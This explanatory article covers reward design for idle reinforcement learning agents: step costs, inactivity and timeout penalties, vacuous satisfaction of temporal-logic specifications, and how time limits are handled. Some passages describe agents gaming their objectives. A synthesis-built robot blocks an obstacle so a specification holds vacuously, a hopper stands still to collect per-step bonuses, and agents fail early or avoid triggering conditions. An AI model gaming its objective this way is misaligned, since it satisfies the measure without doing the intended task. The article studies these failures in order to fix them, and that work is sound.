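# Step costs and inactivity penalties for idle reinforcement learning agents

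## Why do agents end up doing nothing, and which penalties are meant to move them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. In many tasks an agent can get a respectable score by doing nothing, because attempting the task can lose reward and waiting doesn't. Designers often respond by adding a penalty, either for each time step or for inactivity itself. This penalty can be a single number in the reward function. It can also lead agents to hurry, gamble, or fail on purpose, since failure ends the run and stops the penalties.

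### A delivery robot

For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel along a corridor to a door eight steps away, passing a staircase halfway. At each time step the robot is in a state (here, its position in the corridor) and picks an action (forward, back or wait). A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is +1 when the parcel arrives, −10 if the robot falls down the stairs, and 0 otherwise.

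An episode is one run of the task, from start to end. Delivery and the fall are both terminal states, where the episode ends and no further reward or cost arrives. If neither happens within twenty steps, a time limit, written H, ends the episode. The documentation for Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard test problem, calls the first kind of ending "termination" (the car has reached its hilltop) and the second "truncation" (999 steps have passed).

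Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. A delivery on the eighth step is worth 1 if γ = 1, but 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, if γ = 0.95. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critical review of reward functions in self-driving research, treats the undiscounted sum of rewards as the correct objective for episodic tasks. Nearly all the papers it examines use discounting anyway, because it helps deep reinforcement learning. For the delivery robot, γ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

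An idle policy makes no attempt at the task. For the robot, this means waiting twenty times, which gives a return of exactly 0 with no risk. The robot will prefer to wait whenever everything else it knows how to do has a return below zero, and under some reward functions waiting even counts as success.

### Requirements that hold because nothing happens

Suppose the robot's job is to serve customers, and the requirement is "whenever a request arrives, answer it". Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds over time:

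G(request → F answer)

G means "at every step of the run", F means "at this step or some later one", and the arrow means "if … then". The whole formula means that at every step, if there is a request, an answer comes then or later. An if-then statement is false only when its condition holds and its consequence fails. A run without any request has no such step, so it satisfies the formula however badly the robot would have handled a request, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

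People who verify hardware and software encountered this problem long before anyone trained agents on such formulas. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) use almost the same example. They cite the experience of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and each vacuous pass pointed to a real fault in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. Although these were circuits and involved no learning, the figure suggests how easily a competent engineer can write a requirement that nothing tests.

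It is easy to check whether a single run is vacuous. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a timed version of the formula, which requires any request in the first five units of time to be acknowledged within ten. A run is vacuous if it satisfies a cruder formula, "no request ever happens", over the relevant interval.

In the cases so far, the requests failed to arrive, but an agent can also prevent them. The clearest case is from reactive synthesis, where a tool computes a controller directly from a logical specification, with no reward and no trial and error. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells. The robot has to visit two opposite corners repeatedly, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other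 two. Both have to pass through the middle, so a sensible robot waits for the obstacle to move out of the way before crossing.

An existing synthesis tool called slugs produced a different strategy. Its robot waits until the obstacle has gone to the upper part of the maze, then moves into the lower left corner, which the obstacle is supposed to revisit, and stays there forever. If the obstacle hesitates at the start, the robot stays in the middle passage instead. Either way, the obstacle can no longer do what the specification assumes it will, so the "if" part is false and the robot satisfies the specification without doing anything more. According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce strategies of this kind. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) likens the problem to a coach who promises the owners a win on the assumption that no player gets injured, so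 that a single injury releases the coach from the promise.

Majumdar and colleagues correct the requirement itself. Their algorithm accepts a strategy only if, at every point in play, the obstacle could still meet its obligations. The robot that waits and crosses meets this condition, but the parked robot does not.

The same can happen to agents that learn from reward when the reward comes from a formula. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) turns formulas into numbers that measure by how much a run satisfies or violates them, and uses those numbers as reward. An implication "if φ then ψ" scores max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)), where ρ is the margin by which a statement holds. Suppose the rule is that whenever a robot comes within 1 metre of the loading dock, it must at some point get within 0.2 metres of the customer's door. A robot parked 5 metres from the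 dock misses the condition by 4 metres and scores 4. A robot that drives up to the dock and then delivers perfectly scores only 0.2 at the dock. Because the rule must hold at every step, the lowest-scoring step sets the score for the whole episode, so delivering earns 0.2 and parking earns 4. This follows from the scoring rule, but Li and colleagues do not report it as a result. Their own test tasks avoid the problem because they also unconditionally require the robot to reach a goal and stay there, so a robot that never reaches the goal scores below zero.

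The same unconditional demand explains what happened in the experiments of Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, which measured vacuity in trained agents. In one of them an agent crosses a frozen lake under the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", requires the agent to reach the goal, never enter a hole, and visit the reset square later if it ever steps on the activation square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal safely. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square, so the reset clause never applies. To tell them apart, Bacchiani supposes that the reset square cannot be visited and checks whether the run would still satisfy the formula.

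He trained fifty agents under each of three reward schemes. When agents were rewarded only at the end, for satisfying the whole formula, 44 of the 50 left the reset clause unused more often than comparable agents did, by an average of 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra reward for getting closer to satisfying the formula had the opposite effect, by 0.165. In a taxi task, every agent under all three schemes avoided the maintenance warning, so none had to make the maintenance visit it calls for.

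These agents reached the goal or delivered the passengers because the formula or the task reward required it. If "F goal" were removed from the lake formula, an agent could satisfy the rest by standing still on its starting square. Vacuity makes an agent completely idle when every part of the requirement is conditional. Otherwise, the agent still acts but satisfies one clause vacuously, by never triggering its condition.

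### Attempts that lose on average

Now give the delivery robot back its plain reward and suppose that, at its present level of skill, it gets past the stairs nine times in ten. An attempt is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

on average, against 0 for waiting. A robot that waits has made no mistake about its reward. The break-even point is the success rate p at which p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 0, which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%.

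*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* uses this calculation as a general test of reward functions. The test compares the certain outcome of doing nothing with a gamble between a bad and a good outcome of acting, and finds the odds at which both choices have the same expected return. For a car, the three outcomes are staying parked, crashing halfway to the destination, and arriving. The odds can then be converted into kilometres per collision and compared with the record of human drivers.

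In this literature at least, the usual fault was a crash penalty too small to make staying parked the better choice. The review looked closely at ten publications, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked a drive that ends in a crash above leaving the car parked. The other two got that order right but still tolerated far too many crashes. Under the stricter of the two, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the review's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, for which real road safety is the wrong standard.

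The review discusses one reason to keep the collision penalty small, as an objection to its own test. Under a heavy penalty, an agent may correctly learn that it does not yet drive well enough to be on the road, and settle into not moving. For the delivery robot, an attempt is worth −0.1 at a 90% success rate, but would be worth 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45 at 95%. If the robot stops trying at 90%, it never gets the practice that would take it to 95%. Waiting is the best choice given what it can do now, but a poor one given what it could learn to do. This is a learning trap, in which training settles into behaviour that is not the best available because the agent has not found better. The review argues this point but does not measure it. It suggests starting with a better policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

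### Rewards the agent has not found

An agent may also be idle because it has never received a reward. Even without the stairs, when an attempt carries no danger, an untrained agent can't learn about the +1 behind the door until it reaches it by chance.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) revisits Koenig and Simmons's 1993 analysis of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return for each action in each state. If the estimates start at zero and every reward before the goal is also zero, all actions have the same estimate, and the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal by accident. Suppose an agent starts at the left-hand wall of a corridor, with the goal ten steps to the right. If it moves left or right with equal probability and stays in place when it hits the wall, it needs 110 steps on average to reach the goal. With a time limit of twenty steps,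 it will seldom get there.

That agent is useless, but it does move. A penalty on effort can make an agent stay still. In the continuous version of the mountain car problem, a car has to rock itself out of a valley. Gymnasium lists a reward of −0.1 × action² per step, where the action is the force applied, and +100 for reaching the hilltop. With forces between −1 and 1, a car that pushes at random for 999 steps without success loses about 33 points, and a car that sits still loses nothing. A car that pushes at full force and reaches the hilltop in 100 steps would earn 100 − 10 = 90. The best policy is therefore to move, but an agent that has not yet reached the hilltop has seen only the penalties. An earlier description of the problem, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that does not reach the target soon enough "will figure out that it is better not to move" and will no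 longer find the target. This is a designer's remark with no measurement behind it, though the arithmetic supports it.

Inactivity can also originate in the agent's neural network. In *DrM*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn to control simulated bodies from camera images. These agents were often motionless early in training, and the motionless periods coincided with dormant neurons, units whose average output is close to zero compared with the rest of their layer. The main example is an agent learning to hop with DrQ-v2, a widely used method. The agent barely moved while the share of dormant neurons in its policy network was high. As the share fell, it began to crawl, then to stand, and finally to hop. Its reward stayed close to zero for most of that time, so the reward curve alone would not have shown whether the agent was stuck or making progress.

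This correlation doesn't establish which of the two causes the other, but Xu and colleagues used it to design a training method. The method periodically moves the network's weights partway back towards random values. When many neurons are dormant, it moves them further and adds more random noise to the agent's actions. Once fewer are dormant, it relies more on past successes. On three families of control tasks, it matched the best scores of earlier methods with 70%, 45% and 60% less experience. None of these three changes alters the reward, so a penalty is only one way to get a motionless agent moving.

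### Three charges on waiting

Write r for the reward on a given step before any charge. The three common penalties differ in when they apply.

A step cost, also called a living penalty or time penalty, subtracts a constant c from the reward r at every step, whatever the agent does. Over an episode of T steps, this lowers the return by cT, or by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) when the discount factor γ is below 1. In the discrete-action version of Gym's *Mountain Car*, c is 1 and the time limit is 200 steps, so a car that never leaves the valley scores −200.

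An inactivity penalty lowers the reward by d only on steps where the agent counts as inactive under some test. The reward r becomes r − d × I, where I is 1 on those steps and 0 on all others. For the delivery robot, the test might be whether its position has changed.

A timeout penalty K is subtracted from the reward once, on step H, and only if the task is still unfinished then. Discounting weakens the penalty because it always comes on the last step. With γ = 0.95 and a limit of twenty steps, a penalty of 0.2 has a discounted value of only about 0.075 at the start of the episode.

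Here is what they do to the delivery robot at its 90% success rate, if a fall happens on the fourth step and a delivery on the eighth:

| Charge | Return from waiting | Average return from an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.1 |
| Step cost, c = 0.01 | −0.2 | −0.176 |
| Inactivity penalty, d = 0.01 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Timeout penalty, K = 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

With any of the three penalties, the robot now attempts the stairs. Its chance of falling is unchanged and the attempt still loses reward on average, but waiting now loses more. If −10 accurately reflected how bad a fall is, the idle robot was right to wait, and the penalty makes it take a bad risk. If −10 was a rough guess, or if the robot will soon be better at stairs, the penalty may be justified.

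The step cost and the timeout penalty both lower the value of never finishing, so they are natural remedies when attempts lose on average. Designers often use the step cost to make agents finish faster instead. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses a grid world in which walking off a cliff brings −100, and it describes negative rewards for otherwise neutral actions as a common way to get an agent to its goal as fast as possible. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* likewise lists a time penalty of −1 per step, separately from the fuel penalty, which encourages an idle car to stay still.

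Step costs and timeout penalties do little to prevent vacuous satisfaction. If a robot must answer requests during a fixed shift of H steps, with no final task to complete, its total step cost is cH whether it answers the requests or prevents them. A timeout penalty does not apply because there is no task to leave unfinished. An inactivity penalty would penalize the robot parked in the corner of the maze, but not one that blocked the passage by pacing up and down in it. It also would not affect Bacchiani's taxis, which were busy throughout.

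If an agent has not found the reward, no penalty reveals where it is. An inactivity penalty comes closest to helping, because it makes staying still worse than moving and so removes the incentive to stay on the valley floor in the mountain car problem. A step cost works less directly. In Koenig and Simmons's analysis, it makes each action the agent has tried look slightly worse than the untried ones, so the agent explores more widely.

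## When does a constant charge per step change what the agent should do?

A step cost takes the same amount from every step, so what a policy loses to it depends only on how long its episodes last. If an episode runs for T steps, the return with a step cost c is

(r₁ − c) + γ(r₂ − c) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(r_T − c) = old return − c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

The bracket on the right adds up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or simply T when γ = 1. T usually varies from one episode to the next, so the value of a policy, meaning its expected return, involves an average, written E:

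new value = old value − c × D, where D = E[(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)], or E[T] without discounting

D is the policy's expected discounted duration. Write V for a policy's value before the charge. Policy A then beats policy B after the charge when

V(A) − V(B) > c × (D(A) − D(B))

A constant charge per step, c, affects the choice between two options only through the difference in how long they last. The delivery robot's attempts last 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 steps on average and waiting lasts 20, so waiting loses 12.4c more. At c = 0.01 that is 0.124, enough to make an attempt better than waiting, since it was only 0.1 worse without the charge. Larger charges also change which kind of attempt is best.

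The rule for ending an episode can therefore matter as much as the charge. Suppose a task takes 50 steps to finish, and wear on the machine outweighs the prize by 1, so that finishing is worth −1 and idling 0. With c = 0.01 and a limit of 200 steps, there are two ways to set up the episode:

| Policy | No charge | Charge, episode always lasts 200 steps | Charge, finishing ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
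| Idle | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Finish at step 50 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |

If the episode always runs for 200 steps, both policies lose 2 and the idle one still has the higher return. If finishing ends the episode, the finishing policy loses only 0.5 and has the higher return. Discounting weakens this effect. With γ = 0.99, the discounted durations are 86.6 steps for idling and 39.5 for finishing, so the difference between their total charges is 0.47 instead of 1.5.

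### When every policy loses the same amount

If the agent has no influence over the length of an episode, D is the same for every policy, so the charge does not change how the policies rank. According to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, adding a constant to the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged if, for each state, all the runs that could follow have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that never end both meet this condition.

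In a never-ending task with γ = 0.99, a step cost of 0.01 lowers the value of every state by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Researchers sometimes score such tasks by average reward per step instead, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. A step cost of c then lowers every policy's average by c.

A constant step cost doesn't change which policy is best, even if episodes vary in length, as long as the agent can't affect the variation. If a robot's battery has a 1% chance of failing on each step whatever the robot does, and nothing else ends the episode, episodes last 100 steps on average under every policy. A step cost of c therefore lowers every policy's expected return by 100c.

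When the agent controls how long an episode lasts, changing the constant reward per step can reverse what it should do. Knox and colleagues use a small grid world that gives −1 on each step until the agent reaches a goal, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route. If the −1 becomes +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal, because reaching it would end the rewards.

Designers sometimes add a bonus per step to encourage simulated walking machines to stay upright. This is a step cost with a negative c, and it favours behaviour that makes the episode last longest. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged hopper with such a bonus. When they trained it without discounting or showing it the remaining time, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

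A constant can also enter the reward without anyone choosing it. One common method learns a reward function from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, by finding rewards whose sums over the clips predict those choices. If both clips last 50 steps, a step cost of c lowers both sums by 50c and the predictions stay the same. The comparisons therefore cannot determine whether the learned reward should include a step cost, a bonus or neither.

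That is harmless in a task of fixed length, but in a task that ends at a goal it can determine whether the agent tries to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues found that this method performed catastrophically in their episodic grid worlds unless they corrected for the problem, with both simulated and human preferences. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to a fixed length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses a closely related ambiguity and describes a remedy, which is to follow each episode with endless steps in the terminal state, all with a reward of 0, so that the program has a fixed zero against which to set the other rewards.

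### Requirements that must hold throughout a run

A requirement such as "whenever a request arrives, answer it" is never completed, because another request may arrive at the next step. Bacchiani uses a version of temporal logic for finite runs, in which "at every step" means every step up to H and "at some later step" means one no later than H. Even then, it may be unclear until the last step whether the robot will meet the requirement, since it may answer an early request on that step or leave a late one unanswered.

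On a fixed shift, every episode runs to step H whatever the policy, so a constant step cost lowers every policy's return by the same amount. No step cost, however large, can therefore prevent vacuous satisfaction. The same holds if the robot works forever with discounting, since every policy then loses c/(1 − γ).

Adding an early ending can make the agent behave worse. The agent can't fulfill a requirement like "never enter a hole" until the run is over, but it can break it on any step, and designers often end the episode when it does. If nothing else ends the episode early, breaking the requirement is the only way for the agent to avoid further charges.

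Some requirements also contain a goal that ends the episode. A step cost then ranks routes by length, regardless of which clauses they use. Bacchiani's two routes across the frozen lake both take eight moves, so if reaching the goal ended the episode, each would lose 8c and the agent would have no new reason to prefer either. If the route through the activation and reset squares took ten moves, a step cost would favour the vacuous route by 2c.

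### Discounting compared with a step cost

Discounting also gives an agent a reason to finish early, which *Reinforcement Learning* lists among the general effects of discounting. Suppose a robot gets +1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, leaving on step 10 and leaving on step 10,000 both return 1, so the robot has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.99, delaying the exit by one step at the start lowers the return by about 0.01, much like a step cost of 0.01. After 100 steps, another step of delay lowers the return by only 0.0037 under discounting, while an undiscounted step cost still subtracts 0.01.

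In one simple kind of task, a discounted prize and a discounted step cost amount to the same objective. Suppose that γ is below 1, there is no time limit, and the episode ends only at the goal. A prize of 1 on arrival at step T gives a return of γᵀ⁻¹. A step cost of 1 − γ with no prize gives

−(1 − γ) × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = γᵀ − 1

The return with the charge is γ times the return with the prize, minus 1, so all policies rank in the same order under both rewards. That includes a policy that never arrives, which has a return of 0 with the prize and −1 with the charge.

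A step cost and a discounted prize rank behaviors differently when the episode can end in failure. If the robot falls on step 4 and there is no separate penalty for falling, its return with only the discounted prize is 0, the same as for idling. With a charge of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, falling returns about −0.04 and idling returns −1, so failing early is much better than waiting.

Discounting has another limitation as a remedy for idleness. A policy that receives no rewards has a return of zero whatever γ is, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If attempts lose on average, discounting can't push the idle policy below them by lowering its value. It can even make attempts look worse. At γ = 0.95, the delivery robot's fall on step 4 counts for 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57, and its delivery on step 8 for 0.70. An attempt is then worth

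0.9 × 0.70 − 0.1 × 8.57 = −0.23

compared with −0.1 when γ is 1. The stairs come before the door, so discounting shrinks the prize more than the danger.

Discounting also reduces the weight of later penalties. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 10 counts for 8.57 at the start of the episode if it arrives on step 4, and for 3.77 if it arrives on step 20. An agent that expects to fail therefore gains by delaying the failure, and standing still may be the easiest way to do so. A step cost counteracts this by penalizing each step of delay, but discounting limits the total penalty. At γ = 0.95, a step cost of c adds up to at most c/(1 − 0.95) = 20c, even if the agent waits forever.

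### Time limits that are not real endings

The duration D runs to the end of the episode, so the effect of a step cost depends on whether reaching the time limit counts as ending it. The delivery robot's twenty-step limit might be real, because the customer leaves then. Or an engineer might reset the robot every twenty steps only during training, to give it more varied experience.

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain why their software library separates true endings from arbitrary cut-offs, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly distinguish. After a true ending there is no further reward, so the learning method should set the value of the future to zero. After a cut-off, it should use an estimate of the reward the agent could still have earned. Their example is a car race over a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line truly ends the episode,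 a car can cross it on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the line is only a cut-off, the car has to drive as though the race will continue.

The difference enters through the way an agent learns values. Many methods keep an estimate v̂(s) of the return still to come from each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they move v̂(s) towards a target:

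- r, if the episode has truly ended
- r + γ v̂(s′), if it has not

Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues argue that a learner should keep bootstrapping at a cut-off that exists only for training. At a real deadline it should use r alone, but the agent then needs to see how much time remains. Otherwise it can't tell being in a corridor with two steps left from being there with twenty.

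With a step cost, treating a cut-off as an ending makes waiting look too cheap. An idle agent stays in the same state for the whole episode. If it can't see the time, then, as Pardo and colleagues point out, it appears to have a 1/H chance of reaching an ending on each step. With a one-step target, its estimate settles where

v̂ = −c + γ(1 − 1/H)v̂, which gives v̂ = −c/(1 − γ(1 − 1/H))

Suppose there is no prize, c is 0.01, γ is 0.99, and training cuts episodes off after 60 steps. The agent can either wait or reach the goal at step 50:

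| Treatment of the 60-step limit | Cost of waiting | Cost of finishing at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cut-off, with bootstrapping | 1.00 | 0.395 |
| Real deadline, remaining time visible | 0.453 | 0.395 |
| Treated as an ending, time not visible | 0.377 | 0.395 |

In the last row, waiting appears to have a lower cost than finishing, although in use its cost would be about two and a half times as high. An agent that has learned to wait therefore has no incentive to stop. Raising c doesn't help, because it multiplies every cost in the table by the same factor. In a never-ending task, the same mistake can make a step cost affect the agent's behavior when it shouldn't, because states in which time often runs out appear to have lower costs than others.

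Treating a cut-off as an ending is especially damaging when the step cost is the only reward. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these problems minimum-time tasks in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives −1 on every step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal, so the only sign of success is that the charges stop. If a cut-off counts as an ending, the last step before it has a target of −1, the same as a step into the goal.

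Pardo and colleagues tested a task of this kind, a grid world with a charge of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. The agent learned partly by replaying steps from a store of past experience. When it treated cut-offs as endings, a larger store quickly made its performance worse. When it bootstrapped at the cut-offs, it learned much faster, and the size of the store made almost no difference. These results, averaged over 30 runs of one small task, show that the handling of cut-offs matters when there is a step cost. The charge was the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect depends on c.

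An agent can also idle without a step cost if a real deadline is hidden from it. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump once for +1 into a trap that gives -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't see the time can't learn this, and its best available policy is never to jump.

A different grid world led to the opposite mistake. The agent had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or one worth 20. Each move cost 1 and staying put cost nothing. When both goals were out of reach, an agent that could see the time stayed put, while one that couldn't see it moved towards the nearer goal anyway. A true step cost would also have applied to staying put. Every plan from those squares would then have lasted three steps and cost 3, so moving and waiting would have been equally good.

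There is good evidence that short training episodes need not teach short-sighted behaviour in continuing tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopper in episodes of 200 steps, with bootstrapping at the cut-offs, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

Vasan and colleagues deal with the problem by not ending the episode at the time limit. When time runs out, they move the robot to a new starting position, keep the same goal, and continue the count. They also charge for the time the reset takes. If the limit is 100 steps and a reset costs 20, a robot that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of

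−3 × (100 + 20) − 25 = −385

A robot that never reaches the goal keeps accumulating charges across resets. Changing the time limit affects how the robot explores, but only reaching the goal ends the task. Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend treating the time limit as a setting to tune.

Correct bootstrapping also depends on using the right state. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots in simulation, notes that simulators by default return the state after a reset, when the robot is already back at a starting position. Its method stores the state from just before the reset and recalculates that state's estimated value each time the learner uses it, because a saved estimate would go out of date as the policy changed. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for this part of training, likewise uses a future value of zero after a true ending and a separately supplied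 estimate after a cut-off.

Another approach is to let episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing part of the return is negligible. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this and bounds the total reward left out after n extra steps by r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward on a step. For a step cost of 0.01 with γ = 0.99, an idle agent's missing charges total 1 with no extra steps, and bringing them below 0.05 takes about 300 extra steps.

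## Does a step cost help an agent learn, or can it freeze it?

An agent can stay idle even when its reward function makes finishing the task the best policy, because it has to find that policy by trying actions. A penalty affects this search as well as how the policies rank. With some learning methods, a penalty on every step makes the agent explore systematically. A penalty on attempts alone can keep the agent from ever finding the reward, even if attempting the task is still the best policy.

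### How a charge on every step drives exploration

Take again the ten-step corridor, where an agent with a prize only at the goal wandered for 110 steps on average. Now replace the prize with a charge of 1 on every step. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, write out the Q-learning rule for this case. Every estimate, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, starts at 0, and the agent repeats three operations:

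1. Choose the action with the highest estimate in the current state, breaking ties in any way.
2. Take it, pay 1, and arrive in a state s′.
3. Set Q(s, a) to −1 + γU(s′), where U(s′) is the highest estimate among the actions in s′.

Number the cells from 1 at the wall to 11 at the goal, set γ = 1, and suppose the agent settles every tie by going left, which is unhelpful here. Its first six steps are:

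| Step | Cell | Action | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left, into the wall | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 1 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 3 | 2 | left | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 4 | 1 | left, into the wall | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 5 | 1 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 6 | 2 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The estimated values of actions the agent has taken drop to −1 or lower, while the others stay at 0, so the agent soon switches to untried actions. It reaches cell 3 on step 6. Each further cell takes three steps (left, right, right), so it reaches the goal on step 30 without any random moves. With the goal-only reward and the same habit of going left, it would push against the wall forever, because no estimate would change.

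The difference can be much larger than 30 steps against 110. Suppose every wrong move sends the agent back to the wall. A random walker then needs ten correct moves in a row, which takes 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 steps on average, and about 2.1 million in a corridor twice as long. Earlier researchers had concluded that learning from scratch often took exponentially long. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the task or to the starting estimates removes the problem. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* summarizes their result as showing that an agent with a step cost needs at most on the order of |A||S|² steps, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Doubling the corridor's length multiplies this bound by about four.

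This guarantee assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state, that the agent sees exactly which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The delivery robot's staircase breaks the last condition because the robot can't return after a fall. When an agent can fail irreversibly like this, it can also get stuck failing on purpose as it learns.

The step cost also doesn't make the search efficient. The agent chooses each action from the estimates in its current state, so it can spend a long time revisiting states it already knows. Koenig and Simmons compare it with a version that builds a map as it explores and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one family of environments, with 101 states, the plain learner can need 62,475 steps, while the version with the map needs at most 3,974. Over all possible environments, though, no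 method that starts without knowing what its actions do has a worst-case number of steps that grows more slowly than the plain learner's.

### Why the starting estimates matter

The charge produces exploration here because an initial estimate of zero is optimistic when every step costs 1. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons give two remedies, penalizing actions or changing the initial estimates. In the corridor with a prize of 1 and no charge, starting the estimates at 1 has the same effect as the charge. At γ = 0.95, trying an action for the first time lowers its estimate to 0.95, below the estimates of all untried actions.

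Pessimistic starting estimates reverse the effect. If every estimate starts at v₀, one try of an action changes its estimate to −c + γv₀, and this is lower than v₀ only if

v₀ > −c/(1 − γ)

Even a true step cost, which penalizes waiting as much as any other action, can freeze an agent whose estimates start below the threshold. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is −1. If the estimates start at −2, an action's estimate rises to −1.99 when the agent first tries it. This is higher than the estimate for any untried action, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will repeat it. If that action is waiting, the agent waits forever.

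*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the agent again learned faster with the step cost than with the goal reward. The paper links learning speed partly to the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. The smallest gap on the chain was about 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1, 0.0485 with a step cost of 1, and 0.0509 with both.

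These figures come from a single wasted step at the far end of the chain, 59 moves from the goal. With a step cost, the delay adds one more cost at the end, discounted to 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485 at the start. With a goal reward, the delay multiplies the reward's discounted value of 0.0485 by 0.95, a loss of only 0.0024.

The twentyfold difference comes mostly from the scale of the rewards. With γ = 0.95, a charge of 1 − γ = 0.05 ranks policies in the same way as a prize of 1, and its gap is also 0.0024. Multiplying every reward by 20 would multiply every estimate in a zero-initialized table by 20 without changing the agent's choices. The gap therefore can't explain why the charge works better for such a learner, but the optimistic zeros can. A wide gap is more useful when the estimates contain errors of roughly fixed size, because those errors can hide a small gap.

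A larger step cost doesn't always speed up learning either. On a small grid with a goal, lava and slippery floors, the same paper used an optimizer to choose a step cost of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a lava penalty of 1, instead of the usual 0.04, 1 and 1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was correct 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the old ones, averaged over 100 runs. Both the step cost and the goal reward were smaller relative to the lava penalty, so it's unclear from this comparison which change helped.

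### Step costs with neural networks and real robots

A table stores a separate estimate for every action in every state, but a neural network doesn't. When training lowers a network's estimate for one action, it also changes the estimates for similar states the agent has never seen, so untried actions no longer reliably have higher estimates than tried ones. The corridor argument therefore applies only loosely to modern agents.

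The best evidence on such agents comes from Vasan and colleagues, who trained a simulated two-joint arm to bring its fingertip to a target. They used soft actor-critic, a method that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions, and encourages some randomness in those choices. They compared three versions of the task, with 30 training runs each:

| Version | Reward on each step | End of episode |
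|---|---|---|
| Guiding | +1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | when the fingertip is in the target and nearly still |

Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. With the step cost, they learned more slowly and their progress varied more. After training, though, the policies trained with the step cost reached the target about three times as fast on Reacher-Easy and about twice as fast on Reacher-Hard, which has a smaller target. They also stayed inside the target longer. Even when Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the guiding reward, those trained with the step cost did about as well on Reacher-Easy and better on Reacher-Hard.

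The constant step cost does not fully explain this result, because the experiment compares whole task designs that differ in other ways too. The minimum-time version also ends at the goal and requires the arm to stop there, and the agents trained on the other two rewards had trouble stopping. Since both of the other versions have a fixed length, adding a step cost to either would not have changed which policy is best.

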